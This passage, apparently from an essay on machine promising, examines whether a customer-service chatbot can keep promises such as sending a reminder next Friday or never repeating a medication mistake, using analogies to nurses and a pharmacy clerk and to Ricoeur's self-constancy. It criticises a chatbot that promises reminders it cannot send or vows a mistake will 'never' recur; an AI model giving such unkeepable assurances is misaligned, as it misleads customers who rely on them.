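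The second promise is already a mistake on Friday afternoon, because nothing will prompt the chatbot to act next Friday. It could have suggested that the customer set an alarm on his phone. If its standing instructions say that it can't send messages, it had the information it needed to avoid the promise. If they don't, the company failed to tell it what its software can do. Either way, the customer may expect a reminder and not set an alarm. If he complains to the chatbot on Saturday, it may apologise and promise to remember next time, making another promise of the same kind. Telling the company is more useful, because it can stop the chatbot from offering reminders or give it a way to send them.

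The scheduler makes it possible to keep the promise. When the time comes, the software starts a new run of the model, places the note in its context window and sends the customer the message the model writes. The instance that made the promise plays no further part. Similarly, a day nurse might promise a patient a painkiller at midnight and write it on his chart. If the night nurse brings it, the patient wouldn't say that the day nurse had broken her word by going home. He might say so if she had promised to sit with him herself, but a reminder, like the painkiller, doesn't have to come from anyone in particular.

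Acting at the right time isn't enough to keep a promise, since an alarm clock can do that too. Suppose the notes show that the customer has already spoken to his doctor on Wednesday. A simple timer would still remind him to ring. A chatbot that reads the notes and asks whether he still needs to ring is responding to what he was counting on, which is closer to Ricoeur's self-constancy than following the schedule.

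The promise is also distinct from the stored note. If the customer deletes the note because he no longer wants the reminder, he has released the chatbot from the promise. If the company deletes it while redesigning the feature and doesn't tell him, the promise is broken, and the company has to answer for that. If the company sent the message but his phone was off, it has an excuse, which it should be able to confirm from its logs.

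No instance can make the fourth promise on its own authority, because its promise won't appear in the other conversations. Similarly, the clerk couldn't promise that nobody at the pharmacy would ever make her mistake again, though she could promise to raise it with her manager. The developer could make a repetition very rare by retraining the model or by adding an instruction or a filter. But customers can word a question in endless ways, so even the developer would be rash to promise that the mistake will never happen again.

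The customer would also be unlikely to hear of a broken promise, since it would happen in a stranger's conversation, and the stranger wouldn't know that anyone had promised anything. The developer could make a promise that people can check, such as to test every new version on this pair of medicines and publish the failures. The chatbot could then pass that promise on to the customer on the company's behalf. Without such a promise, the customer should treat the chatbot's "never" as a prediction and check his next prescription with a pharmacist.
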